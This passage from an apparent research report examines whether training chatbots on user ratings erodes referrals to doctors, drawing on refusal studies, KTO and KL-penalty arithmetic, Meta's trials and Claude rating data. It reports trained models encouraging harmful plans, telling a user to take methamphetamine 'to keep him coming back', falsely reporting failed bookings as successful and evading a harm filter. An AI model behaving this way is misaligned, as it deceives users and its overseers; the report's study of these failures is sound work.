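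### Even a wrong answer satisfies people more

People can dislike a refusal even when it is the most accurate reply available. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Some replies were correct and others were deliberately wrong. Participants also saw zero, two or four refusals, depending on their group.

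Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with wrong answers, and least satisfied with refusals. They rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they had not simply mistaken them for correct answers. On a five-point satisfaction scale, refusals scored on average about 1.9 points lower than answers of either kind, and wrong answers scored about 0.75 points lower than correct ones.

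The refusals were for lack of knowledge rather than safety, so they correspond to Pasch's technical refusals. They also offered no alternative. But the result is relevant to a chatbot that could answer the low-mood message with either a bare referral or doubtful advice. A user might rate the doubtful advice higher, even if they suspected it was not very good.

A short explanation helped when refusals were rare. For people who saw only two refusals, adding that the system had found too little information, or conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusal from 1.23 to 1.91, which is still close to the bottom of the scale. For people who saw four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

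Four refusals in 18 replies is not many compared with how often chatbots recommend a professional. If explanations for referrals lose their effect in the same way, users might welcome a carefully worded suggestion to see a therapist the first time but dislike it by the fifth. But the experiment lasted about 17 minutes and the explanations were stock phrases, so it can't show how people would react over months to advice that changed with their situation.

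Nahar and colleagues also asked people to rate the system as a whole at the end. These ratings did not differ between groups whose system had refused four times, twice or never. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. A company that occasionally asked users to rate the chatbot as a whole might therefore see no penalty for refusals, while one that collected a thumbs up or down on every reply would see a large one. If users rate referrals as they rate refusals, the penalty for referrals depends partly on whether the company asks about single replies.

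### Disliking a refusal is different from leaving

A low rating does not necessarily mean that the user is about to leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured leaving separately, using logs of real conversations with 15 models. He checked whether the user sent another message after the chatbot's first reply, so this measures retention only over a very short period.

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and grant it in another. Kireyev used this variation to compare many conversations with similar requests, and adjusted statistically for the remaining differences. In one pair from the logs, two users sent the model Vicuna-13b an identical request for a violent speech by a gangster. The model refused one user, who then left, and answered the other, who carried on.

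He analysed each model separately in each source of conversations, and 13 of these samples were large enough for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. Adjustment shrank the raw gap for one model, Koala-13b, from 21 points to 3, because people who send risky requests are less likely to continue whatever the chatbot does.

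The drop in ratings also depended on who was using the model. Refusals by GPT-4o lowered ratings by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but by 2.9 in a sample chosen to contain more risky requests. In one sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, users appeared more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out the opposite. Of the messages they sent after a refusal, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. A retention metric would have counted these refusals as successes even though the users were hardly satisfied.

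A referral could produce the opposite mismatch, since a user who likes the advice may close the app to follow it. Kireyev's estimates and the six samples with no clear effect therefore provide little evidence of how users would rate a referral. His data also come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, and he studied only requests that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky.

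### What carries over to referrals

A bare referral should receive much of the penalty for refusing, because the user asked for help and did not get it. If Arena voters saw one next to an ordinary answer, a sensible guess for the adjusted penalty is between the 21 points for technical refusals and the 37 points for ethical ones. A warm, specific bare referral might be penalised less, given the results for longer refusals and for redirection.

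Most of that penalty would be for the missing help, so a developer could avoid it by having the chatbot help as well.

The evidence suggests that ratings fall much less when a chatbot refers the user to a professional and also helps them than when it refuses. Ethical disclaimers lowered ratings by 7 points, and partial compliance lowered them less than half as much as a direct refusal, even though it left part of the question unanswered. A referral that comes with help doesn't have to scold the user or withhold anything. For an ordinary user with an ordinary question, a penalty between zero and 7 points seems plausible, but no experiment has tested this.

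People in distress might react differently from Arena voters, who are seldom in distress when they vote. Many of those voters are trying out chatbots and judge a referral as they would any other reply. A person who has felt low for a month has more at stake and may already have tried the service the chatbot recommends. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* reports that 25 participants who had called a crisis line rated its helpfulness at 1.12 out of 5 on average, and 16 who had texted one rated it at 1.19. The groups are small, but people with that experience could well rate a reply lower for including a crisis line number, however kindly the chatbot offered it.

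Other evidence suggests that distressed people often welcome referrals. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed people with suicidal thoughts or other mental health concerns about the support they had received from AI. It found that 89.1% of participants had seen AI suggest professional or crisis support, and 97.9% of those endorsed this, the highest rate for any behaviour in the survey.

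The survey result is compatible with a rating penalty. People were asked whether an AI should behave this way in principle, and they may answer that more generously than they would rate a particular reply on a bad evening. A side-by-side vote also measures preference, not approval. Someone can approve of both replies to the low-mood message and still choose the one that doesn't mention a doctor because it is shorter or feels more like a conversation. A referral could therefore lose the vote without annoying anybody, as with the heart reactions at Meta.

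Approval of the advice also didn't show that people acted on it. In the same survey, being advised to seek professional support had no detectable link with contacting a professional. People advised to turn to a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. The survey can't establish that the advice caused the contact, since people with supportive friends may be more likely to mention them to a chatbot.

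The rest of the conversation probably also affects how users rate a referral. In 15 interviews about online mental health services, *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* found that people who thought the service was helpful also liked its crisis numbers, while those who were frustrated with it found the same kind of information insincere. This is another reason to expect users to rate referrals that come with help higher than bare ones. It also means that a low rating for a reply that includes a crisis number may have little to do with the number.

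An experiment that tested only the referral would not need to be large. Suppose that 53% of the people with a preference chose the reply to the low-mood message that didn't suggest a doctor over the one that did. By the usual statistical standards, about 2,200 votes would give a good chance of detecting that difference. A company that already shows users two replies side by side could collect these votes from its own traffic, although it would need to take care not to withhold a referral from someone in danger.

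## How a low rating becomes fewer referrals

A sentence about seeing a doctor may lower a reply's user ratings by only a few points, or not at all. Even a small penalty can matter, because training does not reproduce users' preferences in proportion. A near-even split among users can lead to a large change in what the chatbot writes, or to no change if another reward signal favours referrals. The same arithmetic applies to referrals of any kind, but the available measurements are mostly of ratings in general and, in one case, of refusals.

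### Few people click, and they are not typical users

Most replies never receive a rating. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's programmers use at work. The 372 programmers in the sample clicked a thumb on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Meta's figure for hearts is lower, at 0.1% of messages. People talking about their mood may click more or less readily than programmers, so we can't infer from either figure how often a referral gets a rating.

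Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) argue in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that users tend to click when a reply delights them or, far more often, when something goes wrong. They cite a deployed system where ratings put the quality at 34%, although the corrected estimate was 83%. If satisfaction alone explained the difference, dissatisfied users would have been more than nine times as likely to click as satisfied ones. For a chatbot with a devoted following, satisfied users could be the ones more likely to click.

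Raters may also use the chatbot more than other users do. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely to have clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The link was weak, and the survey drew partly on forums for enthusiasts. Still, daily users see advice to consult a professional more often than occasional users do, so the ratings may over-represent people who are tired of it.

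Researchers can sometimes work around these problems. *Working with AI* (2025) includes data from 100,000 Copilot conversations with thumbs ratings, but bases most of its analysis on a random sample because of suspected strong selection bias in the rated ones. A team that wants to train on thumbs can't switch to a random sample, because only the rated replies have labels.

### From a click to a score

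A side-by-side vote shows the developer which of two replies to the same message the user preferred. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels a single reply good or bad, and the developer can discard unrated replies.

In each case, the label applies to the whole reply. If a user dislikes only the sentence about the doctor, their thumbs-down also counts against the sympathy and the plan for tomorrow evening. The sentence loses reward only if, across many examples, replies that contain it get lower ratings than replies that don't.

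Votes isolate the effect of a referral fairly well because both replies answer the same person. Thumbs are harder to interpret. Chatbots mostly suggest a doctor to people who are unwell or unhappy, and those people may rate everything lower. A reward model could then learn to give low scores to replies that mention a doctor, even though the referral didn't cause the low ratings. The model's input includes the user's message, so it can separate the effect of the referral from that of the user's state if enough unhappy users have rated replies without a referral. But those replies are scarce if 95% of all replies to such users recommend a professional, as *Curbside Chatbots* found for patients and caregivers.

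Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out the usual way of turning votes into scores. The reward model gives each reply a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the vote:

chance that users prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Here exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores predict an even split, and a difference of 0.10 predicts that 52.5% of people will prefer the higher-scoring reply. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the votes as well as possible.

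Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains the chatbot directly on good and bad labels, without a reward model. For each rated reply, it calculates how much more likely the current model is to write that reply than the starting model was. It compares the result with a baseline, roughly how far the model has drifted from the starting model on average. Training pushes the result above the baseline if the reply got a thumbs-up and below it if the reply got a thumbs-down.

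The push fades once a reply is far from the baseline in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it stops the model from learning too much from mistaken clicks. But it could also make a decline in referrals hard to reverse, because a thumbs-up has little effect on a referral that the model has become very unlikely to write.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when people disagree about two replies to the same message, the default version of KTO also makes the more popular one relatively more likely. If 55% preferred the reply that didn't refer the user to a doctor, the other 45% would weaken the push against the referral but not reverse it.

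The developer chooses how much a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down each count. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good and bad labels similar total weight, even if one kind is ten times rarer. A few annoyed users could therefore influence the model about as much as many contented ones.

### How far a small gap can move the model

A model trained only to raise its reward may start to write strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training tries to maximise:

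average reward − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is the natural logarithm of a reply's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model, averaged over the new model's replies. The developer sets β (beta), a positive number. A small β penalises drift only lightly, so training can move the model further to increase reward.

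This problem has an exact solution, in which the new probability of each reply is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution, and that researchers training language models largely rediscovered it.

Now suppose that every reply with a referral earns the same amount less than every reply without one. Dividing the total probability of the first group by that of the second gives:

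new odds = old odds × exp(−gap/β)

The old odds are the share of replies before training that contain a referral, divided by the share that don't, and the new odds are the same ratio after training. The gap is how much less reward a reply earns when it contains a referral.

In an invented example, half of a chatbot's replies to messages about low mood contain a referral, so the old odds of a referral are 1. Replies with a referral get 0.10 less reward than the others.

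| β | Odds of a referral multiplied by | Replies with a referral after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 12% |

If the reward comes from votes, a gap of 0.10 means that 52.5% of people preferred the reply without the referral. Yet when β, which sets the strength of the drift penalty, is 0.1, the model leaves the referral out 73% of the time. Only this penalty keeps the model from leaving it out even more often, and 0.1 is weak for rewards on this scale.

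Only the ratio of the gap to β matters, so a developer who doubled all the rewards would have to double β to get the same result. This makes it hard to say which row of the table is most realistic. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a default β of 0.1 and values from 0.01 to 0.5 depending on the model, but β works slightly differently in that method.

The result also depends on how common referrals were before training. If 95% of replies contained a referral, the strongest pressure in the table would reduce that to 72%. A developer who looked only for missing referrals might think little had gone wrong.

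Repeated training has much the same effect as a smaller β. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle in which a company releases a model, collects ratings and trains it again. If the company did this five times with a β of 0.5, measured drift from the latest model each time, and found the same gap in every round, referrals would fall to 27%, as they do after a single round with a β of 0.1.

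Real training only approximates the formula, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes this about several common methods. Meta's engineers, for instance, had the model write four replies to a prompt and trained it on the one with the highest score, while also penalising drift. Suppose each reply has a 50% chance of containing a referral and the four are otherwise equally good. However small the gap in score, a reply with a referral is then chosen only if all four contain one, which happens one time in sixteen. Most replies also differ in other ways, so a small gap would usually change which reply is chosen only when the scores are otherwise close.

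### When another signal favours referrals

Suppose the company in the invented example adds a safety signal that gives replies with a referral 0.10 more reward. The overall gap is then:

gap = (weight on ratings × 0.10) − (weight on safety × 0.10)

With equal weights the gap is zero, and referrals stay at 50%. With 70% of the weight on ratings and 30% on safety, the gap is 0.04. At a β of 0.05, the odds of a referral then fall to 0.45, and about 31% of replies include one. The safety signal still scores replies with referrals higher, but giving users' ratings more weight makes referrals less common, even though nobody asked for fewer.

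The calculation assumes that both signals score the same replies, which is not always true. Han and colleagues gave Meta's helpfulness signal a weight of 0.7 and its safety signal 0.3, then tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts, but they used a separate set of prompts for each signal. The safety signal scored replies to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and the heart signal scored replies to messages from real users. A message about a month of low mood would probably be among the user messages, where nothing would directly offset a low heart score. Safety training could preserve the referral only if its effects extended to ordinary messages.

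Han and colleagues' heart-based reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on the safety signal instead. They observed this problem with refusals, so it applies most clearly to bare referrals.

### What a rating given on the spot leaves out

Any benefit from a referral comes after the rating and outside the chat, perhaps when a doctor finds that an underactive thyroid explains the user's low mood. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that ChatGPT users could not change their feedback after submitting it, even if they learned something new. The man in Tang and colleagues' study who came to agree with ChatGPT's advice could not have taken back a thumbs-down.

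Some of the people a referral helps most may never rate it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages, and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation. That figure is for written comments, but someone who closes the app to phone a friend won't leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down either.

Another invented example shows when this matters. A thousand people receive a reply that suggests a doctor, and 800 are content with it. Another thousand receive the same reply without the suggestion, and 900 are content. In both groups, 1% of the content people click thumbs-up and 5% of the others click thumbs-down. The reply with the suggestion gets 8 thumbs-ups and 10 thumbs-downs, and the one without it gets 9 and 5.

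The ratings make both replies look worse than they are, but the comparison between them is sound. The odds of a positive rating and the odds that a user is content are both 2.25 times as high for the second reply as for the first. Suppose that 200 of the 800 people content with the first reply leave to ring their doctor before they can rate it. The first reply then gets only 6 thumbs-ups because those people took its advice, and the odds of a positive rating become 3 times as high for the second reply.

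How the developer treats missing clicks also matters. KTO would leave out the replies to those 200 people, whereas Meta's labels would count each one as a reply that got no heart.

Users also can't object to advice they never see. Williams and colleagues list several reasons why user feedback can mislead, including that people judge by short-term effects and do not know everything a chatbot has done. Someone who gets a warm reply with no mention of a doctor has no reason to mark it down for the omission, but someone who is told to see a doctor may find the suggestion tiresome and give the reply a low rating.

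Some evidence suggests that people approve of conversations that may not serve them well. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values, received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. In a separate sample, some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. The study did not look at referrals, and it measured the potential for harm more often than harm itself.

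### Three ways to raise the score

Suppose users mark down the stock sentence "Please consider speaking to a mental health professional." The model can earn more reward by leaving the sentence out, or by softening it to "talking to someone can really help" and putting it where the reader will easily miss it. It can also earn more reward by improving the advice: suggesting that the user book a doctor's appointment if their evenings are no better in two weeks, and offering to help write down what to say.

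Any of these might please users more than the stock sentence. Training can only reinforce replies that the model writes, so which one it learns depends partly on which it happens to produce. Williams and colleagues note that their version of KTO found new behaviour purely through random sampling. Sampling easily produces replies without the stock sentence, since many already leave it out, but it may rarely produce a specific, useful referral.

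Some more invented figures show how much this matters. Before training, 50% of replies contain no referral, 40% contain a stock referral and 10% contain a specific referral with help. Compared with replies that contain no referral, stock referrals earn 0.10 less and specific ones earn 0.05 more. Training at a β of 0.05 raises the share of specific referrals from 10% to 33%. Referrals of both kinds together fall from 50% to 39% of replies, but most of those that remain are specific and offer help.

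If only 1% of replies initially contain a specific referral and 49% contain a stock one, specific referrals rise to just under 5% and referrals overall fall to 16%. Under Meta's method of writing four replies, at least one of them would contain a specific referral only about 4% of the time, compared with 34% when one reply in ten contains one. A developer could therefore improve the outcome by training the model to imitate well-written referrals before using any ratings.

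The effect on referrals also depends on what the reward model penalises. If it gives low scores to "I can't provide the help you need", the chatbot can drop that phrase and keep the referral. If it gives low scores to any mention of a doctor, training will discourage good referrals as well as bad ones. Reward models do learn to score stock phrases. In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often used hearts to close a conversation. A developer can check what the reward model penalises by scoring the same reply with a stock referral, with a specific one and with none.

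In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a user said that their day was going badly, and a reply that offered support resources got a higher heart score than one that asked what was on the user's mind. The referral may not explain the higher score, because that reply also added some reassurance, and the team thought that leaving out the question had helped. It may have scored well because it sounded like the end of a conversation. A reward model that scores such replies higher could rate a list of helplines above a reply that first asks what is wrong.

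Specific advice must also be correct, and hearts are a poor measure of correctness. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was bad at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so a referral to a clinic that closed last year might score as well as one to a clinic that is taking patients.

When the developer combines ratings with a safety signal, a vague referral can score higher than either a clear one or none. Suppose that, compared with no referral, a clear one loses 0.10 on ratings and gains 0.10 on safety, while a vague one loses 0.02 on ratings and gains 0.08 on safety. Averaging the two signals gives the vague referral a score of 0.03 and the other two options zero. At a β of 0.05, training then multiplies the odds of the vague referral against either alternative by 1.8. The company could count how many replies mention getting help and see no decline, even though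 fewer users would learn that they should see a doctor. A safety signal that gave no credit for vague advice would remove this advantage.

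## What happened when models were trained or tested on user approval

Several research teams have trained models on user approval or tested which behaviour gets approval, but none counted referrals. They measured other behaviour, such as encouraging a harmful plan or refusing a reasonable request, so their findings are only indirect evidence about referrals.

### A therapy chatbot trained on simulated ratings

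In the closest experiment, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In one of their four settings, therapy-talk, a user describes a problem to a therapy app, the model writes one reply, the user rates it, and the conversation ends. Ratings were the only reward, so training did not reward the model for keeping users in the chat.

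The users were all simulated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote their messages, which covered 12 problems such as gambling, smoking, overspending and violence. Each problem had two kinds of user. Some depended heavily on the chatbot and wanted it to approve of what they were tempted to do, while others could make up their own minds and wanted to be talked out of it. This gave 24 sub-settings with 3,200 messages each, or 76,800 in total. Each message came with notes on the user's history and character, as if the app had remembered them from earlier chats.

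A separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of replies as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both groups with KTO, and repeated the cycle with the new model. They did not ask the simulated user for thumbs directly because it gave them far too freely.

Before training, the model gave cautious advice almost every time. In the first runs, where every user wanted approval, it began to encourage harmful plans within a few rounds and stopped discussing the consequences. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considered selling medicine from work to pay for more tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

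Williams and colleagues then mixed in users who wanted honest advice, until only 2% of users were susceptible. The model still learned to encourage the susceptible users, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could identify the susceptible users from notes on their character, but a less direct clue also worked. When half the users were susceptible and the notes differed only in favourite colour, the model learned to encourage those who liked red.

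If training removed referrals in the same selective way, a company could easily miss the change. For example, if half of all replies about low mood contained a referral, and training removed referrals only for the 2% of users who dislike them most, the overall share of replies with a referral would fall from 50% to 49%.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasons before replying. A restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days wondered whether a small dose would get him through the week. The model wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", then told him to take the dose. Nothing in its training had rewarded return visits, so a chatbot's talk of keeping its users doesn't prove that its developer rewarded retention. The stated reason may not be the real one, because the researchers pressed the model several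 times in the prompt to explain its goals.

### Safeguards and other models

One of the two main safeguards Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harmful advice in therapy-talk. They did improve the model's results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

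The other safeguard was a filter in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed replies it classified as harmful before the next round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In therapy-talk, the model being trained could still learn to give harmful advice from the replies that got through, even though these were mostly harmless or borderline.

In another setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Without the filter, it learned to tell users that the booking had worked. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often failed to catch.

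A filter like this would probably also miss the absence of a referral, because a kind reply to the low-mood message that never mentions a doctor contains nothing harmful to remove. A developer could instruct the filter to look for missing referrals, but the researchers had no reason to do so. One version of their filter used a long list of rules that required the chatbot to suggest a lawyer for legal matters but did not mention suggesting a doctor for medical ones.

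The shift to harmful behaviour appeared in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, as well as in the Llama model. All these models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. A newer model might be less affected by such training, or it might infer more quickly what each user wants to hear. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective.

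### How much the simulation assumed

Williams and colleagues told the simulated rater that the user "hates responses that refuse to engage with them or responses that feel scripted". A stock bare referral fits both parts of that description, so if bare referrals had disappeared, the instruction alone could have explained it. The experiment can show how a dislike of this kind affects a model during training, but finding out whether real users have it requires interviews and votes.

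Both kinds of user came with the same instruction, yet the model kept giving cautious advice to those who wanted it. A dislike of scripted replies was therefore not enough to produce the harmful advice; the susceptible users also wanted the chatbot to approve of their plans. Someone who asks how to snap out of a low mood has no plan to approve, and might be happy with a reply that mentions a doctor.

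We also can't tell from this experiment whether referrals became rarer. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies for things like harm, encouragement, attempts to dissuade the user and reminders of the consequences. None of the scores counted referrals, and a reply could omit a referral and still score about the same.

The sample replies don't show whether training stopped the model from making referrals, because we don't have the replies it would have written before training. The researchers gave the trained model a second version of the restaurant owner, with the same history but a more independent character. The model praised his three days without the drug, suggested exercise or meditation, and offered to help him plan the week, but it did not suggest a doctor or an addiction service. Neither did a similarly sensible reply to someone who had never tried methamphetamine and asked whether to start.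 The researchers also told the chatbot in its prompt that it was part of a therapy app and was there to help its patient, which gave it less reason to send anyone elsewhere.

Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated users are not typical. They argue that the 2% result makes this less important, because the harm can occur even if only a small minority of users reward bad advice. It is plausible that a similar minority would penalise referrals, since researchers have interviewed people who resented being referred, although most of those people had been given a referral and nothing else.

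El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, cite a growing body of work suggesting that simulated users show substantial promise for improving language models. But how negatively a simulated user responds to referrals will depend partly on what the researchers tell it.

### Ratings of real conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues avoided that problem by using ratings from real people. Their sample contained 563,612 interactions that Claude users rated between October 2024 and November 2025, 79.8% of them with a thumbs-up. They used Claude models to classify each conversation by its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, a user might describe being followed, and Claude might confirm every detail. Another might ask Claude whether a partner is a bad person and accept the verdict, or send the partner messages written entirely by Claude.

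Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions all received above-average approval. When there were signs that the distortion had actually happened, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-ups than average, but those whose value judgements or actions had been distorted gave far fewer.

Sharma and colleagues attribute those low ratings to regret, but regret was often one of the signs used to identify such cases. If a user complains that a message Claude drafted didn't sound like them and damaged a relationship, a thumbs-down adds little information. The high ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs are more worrying, because those people probably hadn't realised anything was wrong. A user could be just as satisfied after a chatbot wrongly reassured them about a month of low mood.

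This does not prove that users prefer distortion. Users rate a single reply, but the researchers classified the whole conversation up to that point, so a thumbs-up may have been for something harmless. The researchers also had no alternative replies to compare, so someone who gave a thumbs-up to a flattering answer might have liked a franker one even more.

Timing could also account for part of the difference. The share of thumbs-ups rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and conversations flagged for potential distortion became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025. The reported comparison pools all the months, so flagged conversations would look somewhat more popular even if users in any given month rated them no differently from others. This effect could produce a gap of at most about 4 percentage points, if all the flagged conversations came from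 the months with the highest ratings.

Only one finding in the study relates to referrals, and the link is loose. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, Sharma and colleagues found groups of conversations in which Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted or had a divine mission, and seldom or never suggested professional help. If such conversations are popular, the lack of referrals may be part of the reason, but so may the constant agreement.

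### A reward model that did not simply follow the thumbs

If users approve of distorting conversations, a reward model might favour distorting replies. Sharma and colleagues tested this with one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers began with 3,600 invented conversations, each ending with a message that invited a bad reply, such as a request to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. They kept the 360 that most often produced distorting replies from a model instructed to validate everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 replies to each. Claude Opus 4.5 judged which replies supported the distortion, and the reward model scored them all.

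The researchers then picked the highest-scoring reply from groups of increasing size, up to all 32. This is a simple way to see what a reward model would encourage, because a larger group gives it more replies to choose from. The share of distorting replies among those picked changed little as the groups grew. If the reward model had consistently scored distorting replies higher, that share would have kept rising.

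Claude's users gave more thumbs-ups to conversations with potential for distortion, but using the reward model to choose replies did not make distortion more common. This suggests that user approval alone doesn't predict what a trained model will do. A developer decides which judgements go into a reward model, and judgements about honesty and harm can offset the appeal of a flattering answer.

The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. The thumbs ratings came from different people having different conversations, whereas the reward model compared replies to the same message. Users might also have shown no preference for distortion if they had seen the 32 replies side by side. Because the reward model was not trained on thumbs ratings alone, the test can't show what a reward model trained only on them would favour.

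Using the reward model to choose the best of 32 replies left distorting replies about as common as before. If another reward signal favoured such replies, this model would therefore do little to counteract it.

The test offers slight reassurance about referrals. Its judging instructions listed recommending a professional as one way a reply could resist distortion. If the reward model had heavily penalised such recommendations, resisting replies would probably have become less common as the groups grew. But correcting a false claim and returning a decision to the user also counted as resisting, and higher scores for those could have hidden a penalty for referrals. The judging also sometimes put replies with no apparent difference into different classes.

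In one of the published examples, the reward model gave a higher score to a reply with a referral. A father going through a divorce asked what to do that night about his eight-year-old daughter, who had screamed at him over her homework and was crying in her room. He had already mentioned that neither of them had a therapist. Both replies advised him to go and sit with her. One, which scored 1.852, added that therapy was essential for them both and offered to talk about arranging it. The other, which scored 1.226, told him that he knew his daughter best and asked what felt right to him.

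The first reply is a referral with help, but it may have scored higher because it was quite forceful. In the other three published pairs, which contain no referrals, the reward model also scored the reply with firmer instructions higher. The judge had classed the reply about therapy as supporting distortion, apparently because it was so directive. A developer using the same test to check on referrals would need to count them separately.

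### Meta's trials with real users

Han and colleagues trained a model on real users' reactions, then released it to some of those users. They compared three versions of Meta AI that differed only in the weight given to predicted heart reactions. They randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million messages.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
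| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts amounts to only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. For the version with a weight of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though one user may leave several hearts.

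The row on refusals is the closest to the question of referrals. The trained models refused acceptable requests about as often as before, even though the heart-based reward model was biased against refusals. Unsafe replies became slightly more common, which could mean that the models were a little less willing to refuse harmful requests, but the difference is small and may be noise. The bias therefore had little visible effect on refusals, probably because the safety signal counteracted it. That signal did not score replies to ordinary messages, so it would have given less protection to a reply there that only referred the user to a professional.

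The tone changed most. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People are likely to mention how they feel in these conversations, so any effect on referrals might be larger there than in the overall figures.

Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to close the conversation. At the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. A company that wanted only to keep people chatting would be unlikely to choose this behaviour, so rewarding approval and rewarding retention can produce different chatbots, even though Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention.

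If the habit of wrapping up also led the chatbot to list helplines more often, those referrals could be worse, because it would have asked less about the user first. Han and colleagues did not report how often the three versions suggested outside help, so this is a guess.

The changes were also far milder than in therapy-talk, probably in part because few of Meta's users were asking for approval of a harmful plan and because hearts never made up more than about a quarter of the total weight. The teams also stopped at different points. Williams and colleagues trained until the ratings levelled off and then examined the highest-rated version, whereas Han and colleagues thought the version with a weight of 0.1 struck a healthy balance.

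Meta's other large trial optimised even less directly for users' reactions. Nie and colleagues, who trained Meta's character chatbots to be engaging, tried predicting several reactions, including hearts and thumbs-down. They kept only the predictions of a thumbs-up and of whether the user would continue, and used them to help select examples for the model to imitate. They describe how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open question.

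Nie and colleagues' main reward came from annotators, who had to flag two faults throughout the project: refusing an acceptable request, and repeating a stock phrase or pattern. Annotators could easily have flagged a standard sentence about seeking professional help as repetition. Training against such repetition might lead the model to word its referrals better or to leave them out, but Nie and colleagues did not report which happened.

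Meta's team also found that optimising too hard for the reward model's scores could be counterproductive. The reward model scored their twelfth version above the previous one on 70.7% of messages from real users, but on only 43.7% of messages from internal testers. When Meta released it to some users, the number who engaged barely changed, and those who did engaged 2.9% less. The team afterwards treated any reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning and aimed for about 60%. A limit like this would also restrain a drift away from referrals, but it would not stop one that had already begun under weaker optimisation.

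Cases from other companies are harder to interpret. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known incidents of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. Chai, which runs one of those platforms, had published research on training its chatbots for engagement. Even if training contributed to the incidents there, nobody could separate the effect of training for user approval from the effect of training for engagement.

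## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later named a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one of the likely causes. The episode is a rare public example of such a reward going wrong in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The evidence is about sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, and neither of OpenAI's two posts on the episode gives a figure for referrals or refusals.

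### From release to rollback

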